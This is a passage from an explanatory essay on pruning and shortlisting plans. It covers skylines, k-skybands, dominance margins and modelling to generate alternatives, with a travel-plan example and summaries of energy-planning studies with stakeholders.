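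Someone also has to set the margin. A separate margin for each score makes more sense than a common one, because a 5-point difference may mean two minutes on the speed score but €50 on the savings score.

The main drawback of using a margin is a longer list. With a margin of 5, a plan that scores 95 or more out of 100 on any attribute always stays on the list, because no rival can beat it on that attribute by more than 5 points. If 1,000 plans are spread evenly over two scores, this alone keeps about 97 of them.

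Another option is to keep the *k-skyband*, which contains every plan dominated by fewer than k others. With k = 1, it is the skyline, apart from duplicates. Only B dominates D, so the 2-skyband includes D. With two independent scores, the 2-skyband has on average nearly twice as many plans as the skyline. In the earlier sorting argument for the skyline, the i-th plan's chance of being included rises from 1/i to 2/i for i ≥ 2, because it only has to be one of the two fastest so far.

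For 1,000 plans with independent, evenly spread scores, the expected lengths are as follows.

| Scored attributes | Skyline | 2-skyband | Margin of 1 | Margin of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 14 | 27 | 105 |
| 3 | 28.8 | 50 | 58 | 170 |
| 6 | 269.6 | 382 | 319 | 490 |

The skyband contains the k plans that each person would rank highest on the scores alone, apart from ties. It therefore keeps the preferred plan of anyone whose unscored concern only moves their second choice to first place. But near copies of one plan can push other plans out of the skyband. If the generator adds a plan at (61, 44), two plans dominate D and the 2-skyband drops it, although D is no worse than before. A margin of 5 still keeps D, because the new plan beats it by only 4 on savings. A generator that produces thousands of plans will probably produce many near copies of its best ones, so the margin is the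 safer rule here.

Both rules leave more than ten plans. If the system then shortens the list by minimising regret over linear utilities, it drops D. The extra plans are useful only if the person can sort and filter a long list, or if the system makes the final cut another way.

### Searching for plans that differ

No pruning rule can keep a plan that the generator never produced. *Modelling to generate alternatives* (MGA) changes the search to look for plans that differ widely from one another but score nearly as well as the best.

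The idea comes from public planning. In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979), E. Downey Brill argued that planning models leave out important elements, so the best plan may lie in the "inferior region", among the plans that other plans dominate, as D does. Brill wanted planners to use models to generate alternatives and stimulate their own ideas, not to find "the answer". Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, added that the missing issues may be qualitative, unknown, or known to decision-makers who haven't revealed them, and that plans with nearly the same scores can involve drastically different decisions. They demonstrated a method called Hop, Skip and Jump on a land use problem from a regional planning commission.

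The method works as follows when the only score is cost:

1. Find the cheapest plan.
2. Choose a *slack*, which is how much more than the minimum a plan may cost.
3. Within that budget, find the plan that makes the least use of whatever the first plan used.
4. Repeat, each time penalising everything that any earlier plan used, until there are enough plans or the search finds nothing new.

Suppose a town needs 100 units of electricity. Each unit costs 1.00 from wind, 1.10 from solar panels and 1.20 from biomass. The cheapest plan uses only wind and costs 100. With a slack of 5%, the budget is 105. The second search replaces as much wind as it can. Each unit of solar adds 0.10, so the extra 5 pays for 50 units, and the plan is half wind and half solar. The third search penalises both wind and solar and uses as much biomass as the budget allows, 25 units alongside 75 of wind.

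A resident who wants no wind turbines would reject all three plans. Supplying the town with solar alone costs 110, so the search can find that plan only with a slack of at least 10%.

Plan D needs a larger slack. If the system scores travel plans by the average of speed and savings, D scores 47.5, about 14% below the best plans' 55, so a slack of 5% excludes it. To be sure of keeping every plan that could be the favourite of someone who values a refund at 30 points, the system would need a slack of 30 points out of 55, or about 55%.

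A large enough slack makes D eligible, but whether the search selects it depends on which differences between plans the system counts. If the system compares plans by ticket type, D stands out as the only refundable one, but if it compares them by route and departure time, D might look like a slightly worse copy of B.

*Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* (Chang, Brill and Hopkins, 1981) compared several ways of searching for alternatives, using a model of a regional wastewater system. Hop, Skip and Jump produced three alternatives with a 10% slack and three with a 5% slack. Another method maximised randomly chosen sets of decision variables within the budget, which can produce unexpected plans. A third generated many plans with existing software and then screened out similar ones. Screening best suits a system that already has thousands of plans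 and must produce a short, varied list.

Early experiments by Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990), reported in *MGA*, support the view that people working with a computer model decide better with a few different alternatives than with a set of similar ones.

### Why a Pareto front doesn't do the same job

A planner could instead add more scores and show the resulting skyline, or Pareto front. Chang and colleagues give several reasons why this isn't enough. Some objectives can't be quantified. Computing the whole front may be impractical with many objectives, and many plans on it are similar. Most importantly, the model usually omits at least one concern, and the best plan for someone with that concern may be off the front.

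In the town example, scoring plans on cost alone gives a front with only the all-wind plan. Adding emissions as a second score changes nothing if solar panels emit as much as wind turbines per unit, because wind is still cheaper. The front would never include a solar plan, however strongly residents disliked turbines.

In *Modelling to generate near-Pareto-optimal alternatives (MGPA)*, Finke, Kachirayil and colleagues (2025) distinguish multi-objective methods, which look for variety in the scores, from MGA, which looks for variety in what the plans consist of. They combine the two by computing a front for measurable objectives, such as cost and emissions, then searching a zone close to it for plans that differ. They applied this to a model of household power and heat for a municipality. Of the MGA methods, this is the closest to relaxed dominance, and it could include D if the zone reached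 5 points behind the front. They warn that the added complexity is not always necessary.

How much variety a small slack allows depends on the problem. Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives*, collected figures from six studies of European and American energy systems. With a 2% slack, wind capacity could differ from that of the cheapest design by up to 47% of that design's total renewable capacity, and solar capacity by up to 68%. Planners can therefore tell little about what an energy system will look like from its cost score. These are the largest changes across the studies, and travel plans may offer less freedom.

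### A test with simulated preferences

A search for varied designs may vary features that nobody cares about. *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* (Lombardi and Pfenninger, 2024) proposes letting people pick their favourites from a first set of designs, then searching for more designs with the same unusual features. People do not need to explain their choices.

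They tested the method on a model of Portugal's energy system with five invented preferences: few energy imports, wind farms spread across regions, little new infrastructure, little reliance on large centrally planned projects, and little hydrogen. The first search produced 260 carbon-neutral designs costing at most 10% more than the cheapest. For each preference, the researchers picked a favourite at random from the 10% of designs that satisfied it best. The system then identified technologies whose capacity in that favourite differed from the average by more than 15%. A second search pushed the capacity of those technologies up or down and produced 270 designs, with an extra run that combined the compatible features of all five favourites.

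The researchers scored every design on all five preferences, weighted equally, and counted the designs within 25% of the best score. These made up about 1% of the first set and 18% of the second. When each preference was considered separately, the second set also had a larger share of satisfactory designs for four of the five. It did worse on the fifth, a preference for little new infrastructure, because pushing technologies to their limits tends to mean building more.

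The increase from 1% to 18% is large, but it was measured by a weighted sum of the same preferences that had guided the search. It doesn't show how well people would fare if they had non-linear utilities or if their favourites were not among the five. Those people could do worse, since the second set was less varied overall.

Applied to travel, the method would detect that people who chose D had picked an unusual ticket type, and it would generate additional refundable plans, perhaps some faster and cheaper than D. But people can only choose D if the first set includes it, so the method needs a varied shortlist to improve on.

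### Tests with real people

Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, gave people sliders instead of a list. They computed 56,050 energy systems for Longyearbyen, a remote Arctic town on Svalbard, including designs that could cost up to 125% more than the cheapest. The 126 residents who took part used five sliders to set investment in wind, solar, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. Each time someone moved a slider, the software adjusted the limits on the others to keep every combination feasible. It also showed seven results, including cost, emissions and visual impact. Most people spent between 5 and 20 minutes on the task.

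Half of the residents chose designs costing at least 91% more than the cheapest. When the researchers asked residents how much extra they would accept, the median answer was 15%. Using that answer to set the slack beforehand would have excluded at least half of the designs residents chose.

The gap doesn't prove that people would pay so much for other merits. The researchers suggest that residents may not have expected to pay, because Norway heavily subsidises the town. The range of possible designs also widens as the budget grows, so people who gave little thought to cost could easily end up with an expensive one. Still, people used the sliders with some purpose. On every measure except the price of heat, those who called the measure a priority chose designs that did better on it, on average, than those who didn't.

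Some residents wanted options that the sliders didn't offer, such as coal, nuclear power or lower consumption. The researchers had excluded coal because of Norway's climate targets and nuclear power because even a small reactor would be too large for the town. People could easily notice that coal was missing because Longyearbyen had run on it for years, but a traveller who has never heard of a particular refundable ticket has nothing to remind them that it is missing.

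Sliders have an advantage over a list of scores because they show what a plan consists of. Someone worried about birds can reduce the wind power even though the software doesn't measure harm to birds. The travel equivalent would be controls for ticket type, carrier and number of changes.

In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) asked people what mattered to them before generating any plans. They interviewed 16 people with a stake in the future energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, including managers, students, staff and a climate group. The interviews combined open brainstorming with a master list of possible objectives and led to 11 scored attributes. For nearly every attribute, the researchers identified technologies that raised it and others that kept it low, then searched for designs that used as much or as little of each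 group as possible. This search and a standard one, with slacks from 1% to 30%, produced 691 designs, including the cheapest.

In a second round, 12 of the participants gave their preferences, two of them jointly, which produced 11 sets of weights and value curves. Most participants rejected the implications of adding up the scores because they did not accept that a good result on one objective could fully make up for a bad one on another. The researchers therefore combined the scores with a CES utility with b = 0.2. With equal weights, plan B is worth 52.1 under that utility and A and C only 36.1 each, so a person with this utility would lose 31% if the shortlist contained only A and C. This is direct evidence against linear utilities from people with a real decision to consider, though the group was small and the questions were about hypothetical designs.

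The cheapest design ranked between about 50th and 200th for the participants. It was in the top 10% for only three of them, and no design was in everyone's top 10%. Showing only the cheapest design would have left out many that they valued more.

However, a model ranked the 691 designs using the stated preferences, without anyone reading them all. The researchers did not report asking participants to choose between the cheapest design and the ones the model ranked higher. The search based on people's objectives found a wider range of values on four attributes, including investment cost and the space needed on campus, than the standard search did. But it produced about four times as many designs, which makes a wider range more likely.

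Asking participants about their concerns helped to reveal gaps in the model, but the researchers could not fill them. Several participants considered the system's reliability important, but the researchers could not include it because the model did not represent it. Participants also suggested adding a heat store and using waste heat from a nearby sewage works, but the researchers lacked the data to include either.

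### Someone still chooses what to vary

The main objection to MGA is that there are far too many near-best plans to list, so someone has to decide which differences to look for. *What is redundant and what is not?* (Lombardi, Pickering and Pfenninger, 2023), which calls the number of alternatives "virtually infinite", compared search strategies on a model of the European power system with 97 locations. For a fixed number of designs, a strategy that found more varied mixes of technology found less variety in where to build the equipment. It could miss designs that spread the equipment more evenly across regions, which may matter a great deal to people living near a proposed wind farm.

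They conclude that no feasible design can be called redundant in advance, and recommend starting with a balanced search and refining it with feedback. But people can give feedback only on the designs they see, so the first search still limits what later searches find.

MGA therefore relies on an assumption about which differences between plans matter rather than which scores matter, and this is often easier to get roughly right. A travel company may not know how much anyone values a refund, but its booking records contain the ticket type, so MGA can search for plans with different types. If the records don't contain a feature, such as crowding or friendly staff, MGA finds a suitable plan only by luck.

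### Asking about limits and concerns before pruning

Some remedies need no new search. A system can ask for hard constraints before it prunes, which avoids the problem described earlier of pruning before filtering. If it asks "Do you need to be able to cancel?" and the traveller says yes, it keeps only refundable plans and shows D. This doesn't lengthen the list and may shorten it, but the system has to prune separately for each set of answers.

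A traveller who would merely like a refund may also say yes, and then lose A, B and C. The question should let people choose between "I need this" and "I would like this". If they choose the second, the system can show the best refundable plan next to the best plan overall and let them judge the difference. Similarly, if a traveller sets a minimum of 40 for savings, the system could add the plan at (100, 39) with a note that it misses the limit by one point. This takes one extra place for each numerical limit.

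Such questions help only if they cover the right concern. The experiments on listing objectives suggest showing people a list of possible concerns and warning them that most people miss over half of their own. If "full refund" is on the list, a traveller who had forgotten that they might need to cancel can tick it. The system could ask people for their own concerns before showing the list, because seeing a few examples narrowed people's answers in those experiments.

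If the system has no data on a concern, as happened with reliability in Bochum, ticking a box for it is not enough. The system can at least tell the traveller that it has not checked for that concern, so that they know to check themselves.

### Reserving places for different plans

A shortlist of ten could give eight places to the highest-scoring plans and reserve two for plans that differ from them in a feature that is recorded but not scored. If the other plans on the list are all non-refundable, one reserved place goes to the best refundable plan, which is D in the example. The traveller doesn't have to mention refunds in advance, and their choices give the operator some evidence of whether they value them.

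Each yes-or-no feature needs at most one extra place on the list, because the other plans already include at least one with the feature or one without it. But a traveller may need a combination, such as a refund and step-free access. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, so the system can't reserve a place for each. It also has to choose a single refundable plan for the reserved place, and the best one for someone in a hurry may not be the best for someone short of money.

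The system can solve the second problem by comparing refundable plans only with other refundable plans. B then no longer removes D, and every plan on the skyline of the refundable plans stays. With 1,000 plans, two independent scores and half of the plans refundable, this raises the expected number of plans kept from 7.5 to about 14. But with ten such features, each with a 50% chance of being present, a separate comparison for every combination would keep about 800 of the 1,000 plans.

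Filling the reserved places at random requires no list of features, but it often misses rare ones. If 5% of the dropped plans are refundable, three random places have only a 14% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 90% would take 45 places.

### Telling people what the system left out

A system can briefly explain how it made a shortlist. For the skyline in the travel example, it could state that it compared four plans on speed and savings, left out one because another was better on both, and did not consider refunds. This adds no plans to the list. In their 2025 overview, Lombardi and colleagues describe five levels of using MGA, the lowest of which is the same kind of disclosure. Researchers who report only a cost-optimal design should at least state that they may have overlooked others that cost nearly the same. At the next level, researchers test a claim such as "this technology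 is essential" by searching for a design that uses as little of it as the budget allows. A travel planner could similarly search for the best refundable plan before telling a traveller that refunds cost too much.

A general warning may not be enough, since the students in the fault-tree experiments were given one and still underestimated what was missing. More specific warnings worked much better in the experiments on objectives. This suggests that a notice should name the attributes the system used and offer a way to see the dropped plans, such as a button that shows the refundable ones.

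Someone who notices that a plan is missing may want to ask why, which database researchers call a *why-not query*. One kind of answer identifies the step that removed the record. D is missing because B scores 5 points higher on both attributes. Another kind of answer gives a small change to the request that would bring the record back. For a ranking by weighted sum, this might mean changing the weights, lengthening the list or both. With any weights, B and either A or C score higher than D, so D can rank third at best. It can therefore appear only on a list of at least three plans, and only with suitable weights, such as 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on savings.

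It is true that B is better on both scores, but that answer could mislead a traveller who wanted D for its refund. A better answer would also list the recorded differences between D and B. To do this, the system only needs to keep the dropped plans and their details. The larger problem is that the traveller gets this answer only if they think to ask.

### What each remedy costs

The numbers of extra plans in this table assume 1,000 plans with two independent scores. The third column refers to the four-plan example.

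| Remedy | Extra plans to read | Does D appear? | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of 5 on every score | About 97 | Yes | Concerns worth much more than the margin |
| 2-skyband | About 6 | Yes, unless a second plan dominates it | Near copies that crowd out other plans |
| MGA | None if the list stays the same length | Only with a slack of about 14% and if ticket type counts as a difference | Features the search doesn't vary |
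| Constraints before pruning | None, or one for each limit | If the traveller asks for a refund | Concerns the traveller doesn't think of |
| List of possible concerns | None | If refunds are on the list and in the data | Concerns without data |
| Reserved places | Up to one for each feature | If refunds have a place | Combinations and unrecorded features |
| Disclosure | None | Not unless the traveller asks to see it | People who ignore the notice |
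| Why-not queries | None until someone asks | On request | People who don't know what to ask for |

Of these remedies, only MGA can find plans that the generator never produced, although the answers about limits and concerns could guide a new search. If a system has already replaced every refundable ticket with a cheaper one, a place reserved for refundable plans stays empty. An operator who sees the empty place can still learn from it that the search needs to change.

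The remedies that add less reading rely on recorded features or on the traveller's own awareness. A margin, which keeps every plan that loses narrowly, needs neither, so it can keep a plan whose only advantage is friendly staff. This protection accounts for much of the reading a margin adds, because the system has no record of which plans have such an advantage and must keep all the close ones.
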